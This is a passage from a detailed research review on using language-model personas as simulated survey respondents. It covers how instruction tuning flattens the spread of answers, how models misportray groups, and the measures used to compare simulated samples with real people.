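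The proposed remedy for flattening is a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A temperature of T raises the probability of each candidate token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.4. Its answers did not score higher than people's on any of four measures of variety until 1.4, when they became nonsense. Even then, they scored higher only on the share of unusual words and lower on the other three measures.

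A modest increase in temperature achieves little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The largest Llama model in Lutz and colleagues' study gave a single survey answer a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, a temperature of 1.4 raises the less likely one to only about 0.007. When a model spreads its probability more widely, a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, whether or not they express an opinion that anyone holds.

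### Whether the argument predicts which groups suffer

Wang and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to portray a group from the outside when outsiders mention it more often than members do. Other people often discuss those who are non-binary or have impaired vision. White Americans seldom mention their own race because they tend to treat it as the norm, so people of other races may write much of the text that names it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing their results. It depends on how much of the text naming each group came from outsiders, which they didn't measure.

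The argument also has trouble explaining the scores for a White person. The models resembled outsiders in 96% of comparisons on the question about life in America but in only 31% on the political questions. A simple count of how many insiders and outsiders mention White people can't explain this difference, because the count is the same for both kinds of question. The argument could explain it if outsiders who write about White people mostly discuss what it is like to be White and say little about White people's views on healthcare, but it would then need separate predictions for each topic.

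Other studies differ on which groups models portray worst. In Lutz and colleagues' experiments, non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas gave the least varied descriptions of themselves, but on survey questions, White personas' answers were furthest from real people's and Black personas' were closest. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models with no profile in the prompt agreed most with White and college-educated annotators. Models can portray a group well on one task and badly on another, so they do not always portray marginalised groups worst.

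Models do seem to rate such groups more harshly than people do. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared five open models' ratings of 50 groups, defined by combinations of identities, with those of 193 human annotators. The models rated Black, gay and transgender women, among others, more negatively than people did, and rated White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively. The models' ratings typically differed from the human ones by 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human ratings.

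Khan and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced human ratings equally well across groups, using a ratio that should be at least four-fifths. All five models fell below this for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. The models were standing in for people who judge groups, not speaking as members, so the results show that models' stereotypes differ from people's but don't show whether a persona resembles an insider or an outsider.

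Models may portray some groups poorly simply because those groups have written little that a model could learn from. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues cite evidence that models can give less accurate and less varied answers for older people and groups under-represented online. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population had never been online. Better labels on existing text would not help a model portray people who are missing from it.

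### How much later training is to blame

All four models in Wang and colleagues' study had further training after learning from raw text. The trainers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored used fewer moralising answers, but they still taught it to follow instructions. The study therefore couldn't show whether learning from raw text caused the flattening, as the argument requires. Researchers can test this by comparing an instruction-tuned model with its base model, which has learned only from raw text.

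In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at successive stages of its later training. Each version answered World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, using descriptions of them about 60 words long. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people's answers vary as much as the real people's.

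| Model | Spread relative to people | Answers that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.60 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 43.0% |

Instruction tuning halved the spread and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The later stages restored almost none of the lost spread, and newer commercial models also had less spread than humans. The base model had too much spread, and some of this was error, since its answers were further from the real ones on average than the tuned versions' answers. Always giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of the respondent, would be right 52.6% of the time, which is more often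 than any model in the table.

Further training on survey answers made the problem worse for some countries. The most accurate model in the study, which Ziaei had trained on other questions from the same survey, matched 57.9% of answers. It retained 70–87% of the spread in people's answers in Western, industrialised and rich countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. A smaller model from another family showed only a small gap between those countries and the others, so the gap may depend on the model.

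In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with three base models and their tuned counterparts. The models answered 59 economic questions from Pew surveys in their own words, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The base models came closer to the real distribution of answers for every group tested. The tuned models' replies were 8 to 14 times more alike, judging by the pairs of words they shared, even at a temperature of 1.5. The base models understated the differences between groups, while the tuned ones exaggerated them. The prompts may account for part of the difference between base and tuned models, because the base models received their personas through an interview and the tuned models through an instruction. Lutz and colleagues found that an interview format makes answers more varied.

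These results are strong evidence against the claim that the first stage of training causes flattening by rewarding likely wording. They are consistent with the mathematics of cross-entropy and with the good performance of GPT-3, which was also a base model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models learn an outside view from their training text. Occhipinti and colleagues found that, without a profile, base models matched White annotators better than Black ones, and by a wider margin than tuned models did. But the harm from adding a profile appeared only in tuned models. None of these three studies collected outsiders' imitations, so they don't show whether a base model's personas would sound like members or like outsiders. Tuned models may also still represent how varied a group is but answer each time as its typical member.

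### The moral objection

Wang and colleagues also raise an objection that better models would not remove. When a researcher replaces a group's members with a model, someone else speaks for them, as has long happened to some groups. Parents and carers, for example, have often spoken for autistic people, and have pressed for medical treatment where autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to learn about blindness, although a newly blindfolded person doesn't deal with the world as a blind person does.

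Philosophers call this kind of wrong epistemic injustice, which means failing to give people due credit as sources of knowledge. The people wronged may lose a say in decisions that rest on the research. Misportrayal adds to the harm by presenting outsiders' beliefs as the group's own testimony, and flattening adds to it by hiding disagreement within groups that others already tend to portray as all the same.

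This problem is most serious for questions whose answers are true only because a member of the group gives them, such as what it is like to be non-binary. It matters less for political opinions, which identity influences but doesn't decide, and less still for most annotation. Wang and colleagues accept that a model may be useful in a pilot study, when human participants would cost too much, or when the material would distress them. A defender of silicon sampling could go further and argue that leaving a group out because it is expensive to reach also silences it. This argument is fair when the alternative is no information at all, but weaker when a researcher could have paid a hundred people $12 an hour.

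Wang and colleagues also object that persona prompts treat identity as fixed, as though being a Black woman came with a set of opinions and a way of talking. GPT-4 was asked to comment on a friend's plan to move to a new planet. It began with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when playing a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when playing a White man.

Some researchers use demographic personas only to collect a wide range of ideas. Wang and colleagues compared these personas with prompts based on personality types, political leanings, star signs and short random biographies, such as that of someone with a cat named George. On every model, at least one of these alternatives produced answers at least as varied as those from the demographic prompts. The random biographies usually produced the most variety, although GPT-4's replies looked more varied partly because they repeated details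 from the biographies. A designer who wants many different reactions to a new app can therefore get them without assigning the model a race, gender or disability.

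## The view that models answer as a group's typical member

The narrow spread of instruction-tuned models' answers has two possible explanations. A model may not have learned how much a group's members disagree, or it may have learned this quite well and still give the same answer every time it is prompted to answer as a member.

Suppose 60% of retired farmers in some region support a tariff. A model that worked like a random sample of them would answer yes in about 60 of 100 calls. A model that always answered as the typical retired farmer would answer yes in all 100, even if it gave the correct figure of 60% when asked directly. In that case, a poll based on the 100 answers would be badly wrong, but researchers could get the right figure by asking for the percentage instead, without giving the model any new information about farmers.

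### Describing a group and answering as a member

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a group's opinions from the same model. They read the probability the model gave each answer as its next token, had it write 30 answers in a row, or asked it to state the percentage for each answer. The groups included Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and the populations of different countries. Some prompts only named the group, and others also gave its real answers to five similar questions.

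They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted shares for each option. The distance is 0 when the prediction matches exactly. If a group splits 60–40 and the model predicts 100–0, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.4.

GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote 30 answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used its next-token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.363. Several earlier studies used only next-token probabilities, which in this test would have made GPT-4 look worse than a guess that ignores the group. Anthropic's Opus had the largest gap between stating percentages and writing answers, with errors of 0.226 and 0.325. Some of that gap may come from the short list, since even a perfect sampler limited to 30 draws would have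 an error of 0.115.

A model can describe a group better than it imitates one, but the percentages the models stated were still not especially accurate. On the American survey questions and a set of questions about books, GPT-4's average error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the same percentages. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base a survey on people's guesses about one another. The models also stereotyped some groups. When told only to answer as Democrats, they chose "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, whereas the real figure was 12%.

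### Why the model can't flip a coin

Jang and colleagues studied the same gap with simpler tasks. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. They also told it to choose 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. It always chose 1, so it avoided the excluded answers but didn't split its choices between 1 and 5.

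Raising the temperature can't fix this, as with the largest Llama model in Lutz and colleagues' study. GPT-4o made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B, so a 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. Asking for a mixture moved GPT-4o further towards A, which was only about 665 times as likely as B without any instruction about percentages.

Jang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make GPT-4o's answers follow a target distribution. They gave it a simple procedure that works for any distribution, which is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the answer. To answer A 70% of the time, for example, the model should answer A whenever the number is below 0.7. In the 70–30 task, all the numbers GPT-4o picked were between 0.23 and 0.65, so the procedure gave A every time. In tasks with five possible answers,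 GPT-4o often didn't follow the procedure. When the five answers were meant to be equally likely, its answer matched the number it had just written only 37.5% of the time.

The procedure failed mainly because it depends on a random number, which GPT-4o can't produce. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of them. Simpler instructions to reason in steps, and prompts that described the model's bias, did little better. Across five tasks, all eight methods that request one answer at a time had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52.

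When GPT-4o wrote 20 answers in a single call, the average error fell to 0.03. The model still wasn't sampling randomly, because its lists were in almost the same order on every call, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated heads and tails. Writing a list is another way of describing the proportions, which may explain why the 30-answer method worked fairly well for Meister and colleagues. The model failed again when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one answer.

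These tasks don't show that a model has learned anything about people, since the prompt contained the correct percentages and the model had to do little more than repeat them. The more relevant test used 100 Pew survey questions. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, each with six attributes, and the pooled answers had an error of 0.46. When it described the distribution of answers in a single call with no persona, the error was 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't help, with an error of 0.48.

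For a smaller set of questions and personas, Jang and colleagues repeated each call 50 times. In 57% of cases, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Silicon sampling needs answers that reflect the disagreement among the many people who fit a six-attribute profile. Identical answers would be reasonable if each persona stood for one individual, since people often repeat themselves too.

GPT-4o's success in the survey test doesn't show that it had learned how opinions vary among, say, Hispanic Republicans in their thirties, because it was describing the whole American public. The comparison by Meister and colleagues covers particular groups, but only broad ones. Jang and colleagues say in their paper's title that such models "cannot" sample, which is too strong for some newer models. In the 70–30 task, GPT-5.4 gave the more common answer in 77% of calls, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every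 time.

A group's "typical" answer can mean its most common answer or its average. GPT-4o usually settled on one option, often the most common one. Suppose three groups of equal size support a policy at 55%, 60% and 40%, so overall support is about 52%. A model that always gives each group's most common answer reports 100%, 100% and 0%, or 67% overall. A model that gave each group's average on a fine enough scale would get the total right and lose only the disagreement within each group. Persona polls can therefore get the overall result wrong even when the model has learned the correct percentages for every group.

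### How far later training explains the narrowing

The experiments by Ziaei and by Grief-Albert and colleagues suggested that the training after the first stage narrows models' answers. There is a mathematical reason to expect this when that training rewards single answers. Suppose people rate "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0.9. If the model says yes with probability p, its average reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9,

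which is largest when p = 1. A slight preference among raters is enough to make one answer the best response every time. Cross-entropy gives no such incentive. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which preserves some of the original mixture of answers.

Jang and colleagues tested several small models on tasks like the 70–30 one. Instruction tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferred answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training doesn't always raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, but not on instructions,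 had an error of 0.17.

The base models had seen worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models hadn't, so the prompts might have caused part of the difference. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and moved the model's weights gradually from the base version to the tuned one. In Qwen2.5, the error rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.46. It reached 0.52 when they moved the weights past the tuned version by another quarter of that distance.

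This is good evidence that instruction tuning damages sampling in small models, but it doesn't identify which part of the tuning is responsible. OLMo 2's training stages build on one another, so they don't show what preference training would do by itself. Mistral's error more than doubled, although its developers describe no reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward argument can't explain that, or the rise in OLMo 2's error after training on example answers, which normally uses cross-entropy. Perhaps the example answers were too uniform. The base models were also unreliable samplers, since all three failed the uneven tasks with five options.

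Two other works often come up in this argument. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's output less diverse than training on example answers does. That makes it a plausible cause of narrow personas, but diverse text doesn't necessarily reflect the real spread of opinion. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models' opinions differ systematically from those of demographic groups, and that some models trained on human feedback tend to lean left. This finding concerns where a model's opinions lie, not how much they vary, so a model could lean left and still show as much disagreement as people do.

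### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

Suchecki and Florès also ran the most detailed test of how much a persona determines a model's answers. They took 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini play each of the 14,000. The 31 attributes in each profile were the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and the person's own ratings of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. The models answered 15 of the survey's questions, each in a separate call, on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change.

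For people and for each model, Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression that predicted answers from the 31 attributes, and tested it on respondents that they had left out of the fitting. The share of variance it predicted, R², was 0.192 for people, 0.695 for Gemini and 0.731 for GPT-5-mini. A high share might only mean that a model's answers vary little, so they also calculated, for each question,

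explained variance = R² × (variance of the model's answers ÷ variance of people's answers).

This puts everything on one scale, where 1 is the total variance of people's answers. The table gives averages over the 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
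| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The same attributes produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers also lacked most of the disagreement found among people with similar profiles. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona accounted for a variance of about 1.22 in both models' answers, more than the total variance in people's answers.

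Careless survey answers could make people look less predictable than they are, so Suchecki and Florès calculated how much noise it would take to explain the gap between people and models. If half the variance in human answers were noise, the corrected R² for people would be 0.383, compared with 0.880 for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. For a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance to close the gap.

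Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly restores little of the missing disagreement. It answered every question three times for 1,000 of the personas, and the variance between repeated answers was 0.098, or 12% of the variance in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain. Gemini had no such test and ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely token every time. Its results therefore can't show whether its answers would vary as people's do at a higher temperature.

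Florès is affiliated with the company FlashInsight and with Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas. The conclusions only partly favor companies that sell simulated respondents. Suchecki and Florès support using simulated respondents to pretest questionnaires and compare broad segments of a population, but not as digital twins of individuals or as a guide to differences within a segment.

### How typical the answers are

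A persona could closely determine a model's answer without that answer being typical of the people who fit the persona. To test whether the answers were typical, Suchecki and Florès needed the conditional mean, the average answer of the real people who share a profile. Hardly any two people share all 31 attributes, so they estimated this mean with the regression's prediction from human data. They then correlated the models' answers with this estimate and with the answers of the matched individuals.

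Two benchmarks help interpret the results. The answers of a model that always gave the conditional mean would correlate perfectly with that mean, and at √0.192, or 0.44, with the matched individual's answers. The answers of a random person with the same profile would correlate at 0.44 with the conditional mean but at only 0.19 with the matched individual's, because the two people would share only the profile.

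| Who answers | Correlation with the conditional mean | Correlation with the matched individual |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect conditional mean | 1 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| A random person with the same profile | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Both models fall between the two benchmarks, closer to the random person. They follow the predictable differences between people better than an individual does, but Gemini's correlation of 0.59 means that it shares only about a third of its variance with the conditional mean. The regression is imperfect, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Even so, the study supports over-determination much more strongly than the idea that models give the average answer of real people with a profile, because the models give the answer they treat as typical.

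The models' answers were also too high or too low overall, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Both models portrayed people as less religious, more worried about climate change and much more interested in politics than they were. About 20% of the real respondents said they were "not at all" interested in politics, but the models chose that answer 0.1% of the time.

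A further test by Suchecki and Florès is less convincing. They subtracted these overall errors and measured the average squared distance between each answer and the conditional mean. The models were closer to the mean, at 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.808 for people. But any answers that vary little do well on this measure. Assigning the overall human average to all 14,000 people would give a distance of about 0.2, lower than either model's. The correlations are better evidence, because a constant answer can't correlate with anything.

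### The lens model

Suchecki and Florès interpret these results using the lens model, a theory of judgement from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a judge uses observable cues to estimate something that can't be observed directly. Someone might guess how religious a stranger is from the stranger's age, country and attachment to tradition. A cue's validity is how closely it is actually related to religiousness, and its utilisation is how much weight the judge gives it. A judge can go wrong by relying heavily on a cue that seems relevant but has little validity.

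Because the design is matched, people's answers show how useful each attribute is as a cue, and the model's answers show how much weight the model gives it. Suchecki and Florès added the attributes to the regression in many different orders and averaged how much each one improved the prediction. For people, values accounted for 37% of what the regression could predict and country for 32%. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 70% and 9%, and Gemini's fell in between.

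The models relied most on cues close in meaning to the question. When the question was whether governments should reduce differences in income, a person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers but only 14% of the predictable part of people's. Country was the best single cue for people, at 36%, presumably because views on redistribution depend on how much a country already redistributes. The prompt may have contributed to the models' reliance on values, since it always listed them last, just before the question.

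The models' answers depended on at least as many attributes as people's did. By one measure, the predictable part of people's answers depended on the equivalent of 6 equally important attributes, compared with about 8 for Gemini and 7 for GPT-5-mini. The models differed from people in which attributes mattered and how strongly.

If the same few values drive the answers to many questions, those answers will rise and fall together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which for 15 questions equals

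15² ÷ (sum of the squares of all the correlations in a 15 × 15 table).

If answers to the 15 questions are unrelated, only the 15 correlations of each question with itself count, and the ratio is 225 ÷ 15 = 15. If all the answers move together perfectly, the ratio is 225 ÷ 225 = 1. It was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated people varied in about half as many independent ways as the real people, which limits how many kinds of real person they can represent.

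This result is less secure than the one about explained variance, because random error in people's answers weakens the correlations between questions and raises their ratio. If 70% of the variance in every human answer were reliable, correcting for the error would reduce the human ratio to about 7. If only half were, the ratio would fall to about 4.7, and most of the gap would disappear.

The lens model also helps explain how a language model can do well on groups and badly on individuals. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a simple rule, applied consistently, tends to predict better than a person's overall impression, even when the rule's weights are imperfect. Such a rule captures what a few cues can predict and leaves out everything else about a person. Suchecki and Florès claim only that a language model's answers look as if such a rule had produced them, not that the model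 contains one. If they are right, a persona's answer is better understood as a judgement about a person than as a reply from one. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that models speak for groups as outsiders would, although the study didn't collect outsiders' answers for comparison.

### Hiding the most important cues

An attribute can predict a model's answers without influencing them if it is correlated with another attribute that does influence them. So for each question, Suchecki and Florès removed the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers and asked 1,000 of the personas again. In a second version, they kept the three attributes listed but replaced their values with "not recorded".

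In this smaller sample, the persona explained 0.427 of human variance before the deletion, 0.230 after it, and 0.219 in the "not recorded" version. The last two figures are similar, which suggests that GPT-5-mini changed its answers because it had lost information, not because the prompt was shorter.

When the profiles contained less information, the total variance in GPT-5-mini's answers fell from 0.613 to 0.428. The total would have stayed the same if the model had been drawing a random person who fitted each profile. The attributes would have explained less of the variance, but each profile would have fitted a wider range of people, and their disagreement would have made up the difference. Instead, the unexplained variance barely rose, from 0.186 to 0.198, and the most common answer to each question rose from 45% of answers to 55% on average.

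That is how an expected answer should behave. The less someone knows about a stranger, the closer their best guess about that stranger will be to the guess they would make about anybody. This experiment therefore supports the third view more strongly than the comparison of distances does, though it covers only one model.

GPT-5-mini also gave more weight to some of the remaining attributes, which recovered 14–19% of the lost explained variance. In an earlier run that hid only the most important attribute, the second most important one became the most important for 13 of the 15 questions. A good statistical predictor would also rely more on related cues when it lost its best one, so this substitution isn't necessarily a fault. But nothing in GPT-5-mini's answers indicated that it had less information.

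Exceptions included interest in politics and both questions on immigration, where the persona explained more of the variance after the deletion than before. For life satisfaction, by contrast, about 90% of the explained variance disappeared once GPT-5-mini no longer had the person's income situation, health and main activity.

### Asking for the distribution

If models contain more information about a group's disagreements than their single answers show, researchers should ask for the distribution of answers instead of collecting many answers. Jang and colleagues found that this worked on three small open models as well as GPT-4o. On the Pew questions, Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of the distribution had an error of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for its pooled persona answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the errors were 0.24 and 0.53.

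GPT-4o's descriptions were more accurate than its personas even on subjects it knew less well. On the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for its personas. Across all 100 questions, the two errors were almost uncorrelated, so knowing a subject better didn't make the personas more accurate.

A description is still only as good as what the model has learned. If nobody has surveyed a group, researchers can't check the description in advance, and it may repeat the stereotypes that Meister and colleagues found. A description also doesn't provide the individual respondents that simulations of conversations or markets need.

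For those uses, Jang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the order of the options and the wording of the question from one call to the next. This reduced the error of GPT-4o's persona answers from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variation wasn't just noise. Jang and colleagues don't know why the method works. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

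Meister and colleagues propose having the model state the probability of each answer, then using an ordinary random-number generator to pick one. A program can easily draw answers at given probabilities, which GPT-4o could not do, and this would restore disagreement on any single question if the stated probabilities were right. But if the program drew each answer separately, only the profile would connect one simulated person's answers. Among real people with the same profile, someone who thinks most people can't be trusted is also more likely to think most people are unfair. To preserve that pattern, the model would have to state how answers to different questions are correlated, or update its probabilities after each draw.

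## Whether matching a group's averages means matching its people

A simulated sample can match a population's average answer and still leave out most of its disagreement, as in the earlier example of two groups on a seven-point scale. Algorithmic fidelity requires not only correct averages but also that opinions and characteristics go together as they do in people. According to the other two views, much of this pattern will be missing or distorted.

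In an early test, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and co-authors compared simulated survey answers with real ones from the American National Election Studies. Average opinions were similar, but the simulated opinions varied less, according to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025). Bisbee and co-authors also ran regressions, which estimate how an opinion changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same. The estimates from simulated answers often differed markedly from those based on real answers, and some had the opposite sign. A researcher who relied on them could report that an opinion becomes more common with age when it actually becomes less common.

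### National averages and individual Europeans

Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the same data to test how well language models match national averages and how well they match individuals. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 European Social Survey questions in the role of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated national averages with the real ones.

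When the profiles gave only gender, age and birth year, Qwen's median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone also gave 0.52. A full profile of 20 facts gave 0.44, so the extra information made the averages slightly worse. Household income accounted for much of that drop.

Within each country, the simulated answers barely correlated with the answers of the people they were meant to match. The median correlation was at most 0.028 for either model, or less than 0.1% of the variance in real answers. A regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, or about 4% of the variance, though it had the advantage of being fitted to people's answers. When Qwen repeated the survey, 95% of the variation among its simulated people within a country was random, and this noise cancelled out in the country's average.

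Some of this failure came from how the prompts presented the questions. Most prompts gave a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, without saying what the ends meant. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, and 10 of these had scales that ran against the direction of the question. On 22 questions, labelling the ends in words largely fixed the reversals and raised the median correlation with individuals from 0.010 to 0.079.

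Larger models may also do better. Suchecki and Florès, who used the same survey, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 with matched individuals. But their profiles included each person's ratings of 21 values, and their correlations reflect differences between countries as well as within them. Chuyao Wang's near-zero result may therefore be specific to small models with demographic profiles. More generally, success with averages didn't predict success with individuals. Qwen's averages followed the real ones more closely for Switzerland than for Israel (0.91 against 0.75 across the 42 questions), but its correlation with individuals was lower in Switzerland (0.014) than in Israel (0.077).

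Even the national averages were not very useful. Chuyao Wang estimated each country's average from those of its regional neighbours, without any language model. These estimates ranked the countries somewhat better than Qwen with full profiles (0.55 against 0.44) and were much more accurate, with a typical error of 5.6% of the scale compared with 18%. They were closer to the actual figures on 41 of the 42 questions.

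### Missing disagreement and minority opinions

A more capable model had a similar problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* had GPT-5.4 play 2,012 real World Values Survey respondents in Singapore, using 14 facts about each, and answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The model's averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderately accurate by the study's standards. But its answers varied less than the respondents' on every question, and their standard deviation was on average only 23–24% of the real one.

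When asked to rate the death penalty from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 2.99. When GPT-5.4 answered a few questions at a time, it averaged 5.39 with a standard deviation of 0.64. The average was fairly close, but most of the disagreement was missing. On seven ethical questions, including those on theft, bribery and benefits fraud, every simulated person gave the lowest answer. Real people averaged 2.51 on benefits fraud, so some of them must have found it at least partly justifiable. The main exception was homosexuality, where the model retained about two-thirds of the real standard deviation. The study suggests that GPT-5.4 identified this as a live moral dispute in Singapore.

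GPT-5.4 also distorted how opinions go together. The study compared the strength of association between each pair of questions in the model's answers with the strength in people's real answers. For immigration, these strengths correlated at 0.28 when the model answered in small batches and 0.42 when it answered all at once. For ethics, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.69. Another random sample of the same Singaporeans would have produced correlations of almost 1. In Argyle and colleagues' third test, GPT-3 matched people's associations much more closely, but it received eleven of each person's real answers, while GPT-5.4 received only a profile.

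Flattening removes minority opinions in particular, and a common way of scoring models rewards this. Suppose 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no. A model that always says yes matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the real split matches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. In general, if a share pᵢ of the group holds opinion i and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ, then

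expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

Li and colleagues prove that a model matches individual people's answers most accurately when it always gives the group's most common opinion. They suggest that models flatten groups for this reason, and compare the result to Heidegger's "das Man", the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. This explanation assumes that training rewards matching individual answers. The first stage of training doesn't, since cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true mix of answers. Still, the proof shows that accuracy is a poor test of whether a model represents a group, because the most accurate model leaves out everyone who holds a less common opinion.

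Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three Llama models on American survey questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants, using personas that covered 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. On immigration, a perfect simulation, meaning one that reproduced the real split in every subgroup, would have been right 45% of the time. A model that always gave the subgroup's most common answer would have been right 59% of the time. All four models scored 55%, which they could only do by concentrating their answers on popular opinions more than people do. The subgroups had only about 16 real respondents on average, and small samples tend to look more uniform than the populations they come from, so a perfect simulation would probably have scored even lower.

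The models' answers about abortion also depended on how finely the researchers divided the population. When the personas included sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model most often answered that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion. When the researchers added religion, the two models most often answered that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, sorting the same people into smaller subgroups can't change the overall result. A model's success with men and women overall is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with, say, Catholic men with degrees.

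### The respondent coverage gap

Even a sample with the right average and the right spread on every question could consist of people who don't exist. Half of a country might support higher taxes and half might attend church weekly, but this doesn't say how many people do both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare whole people. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, takes four steps:

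1. Write each person, real or simulated, as a list of answers to the same questions.
2. Measure the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. On a scale, the difference is a fraction of the scale's length. For options with no order, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.
3. For each real person, find the distance to the nearest simulated person. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the distance that only the worst-represented 5% of people exceed.
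4. Do the same for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person, and divide the first figure by the second.

If H is the set of real people and G the set of simulated ones, then

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(H → G) ÷ d₉₅(H → H).

A value of 1 means the simulated people cover the group as well as another sample of real people would. A value of 1.2 means the worst-represented people are about 20% further from the nearest simulated person than from the nearest real one.

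Reversing the direction of the first distance gives a second measure, the off-support ratio:

off-support ratio = d₉₅(G → H) ÷ d₉₅(H → H).

It is above 1 when some simulated people are unusually far from anyone real.

Suppose four people answer two questions on scales from 0 to 10, and their answers are (1, 1), (2, 2), (8, 8) and (9, 9). Each person is 0.1 from the nearest other person. With so few people, we can use the largest of these distances instead of the 95th percentile.

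| Simulated people | Average answers | Coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), (3, 3), (7, 7), (8, 8) | 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 9), (2, 8), (8, 2), (9, 1) | 5 and 5 | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 5) four times | 5 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| (2, 2) four times | 2 and 2 | 7 | 0 |

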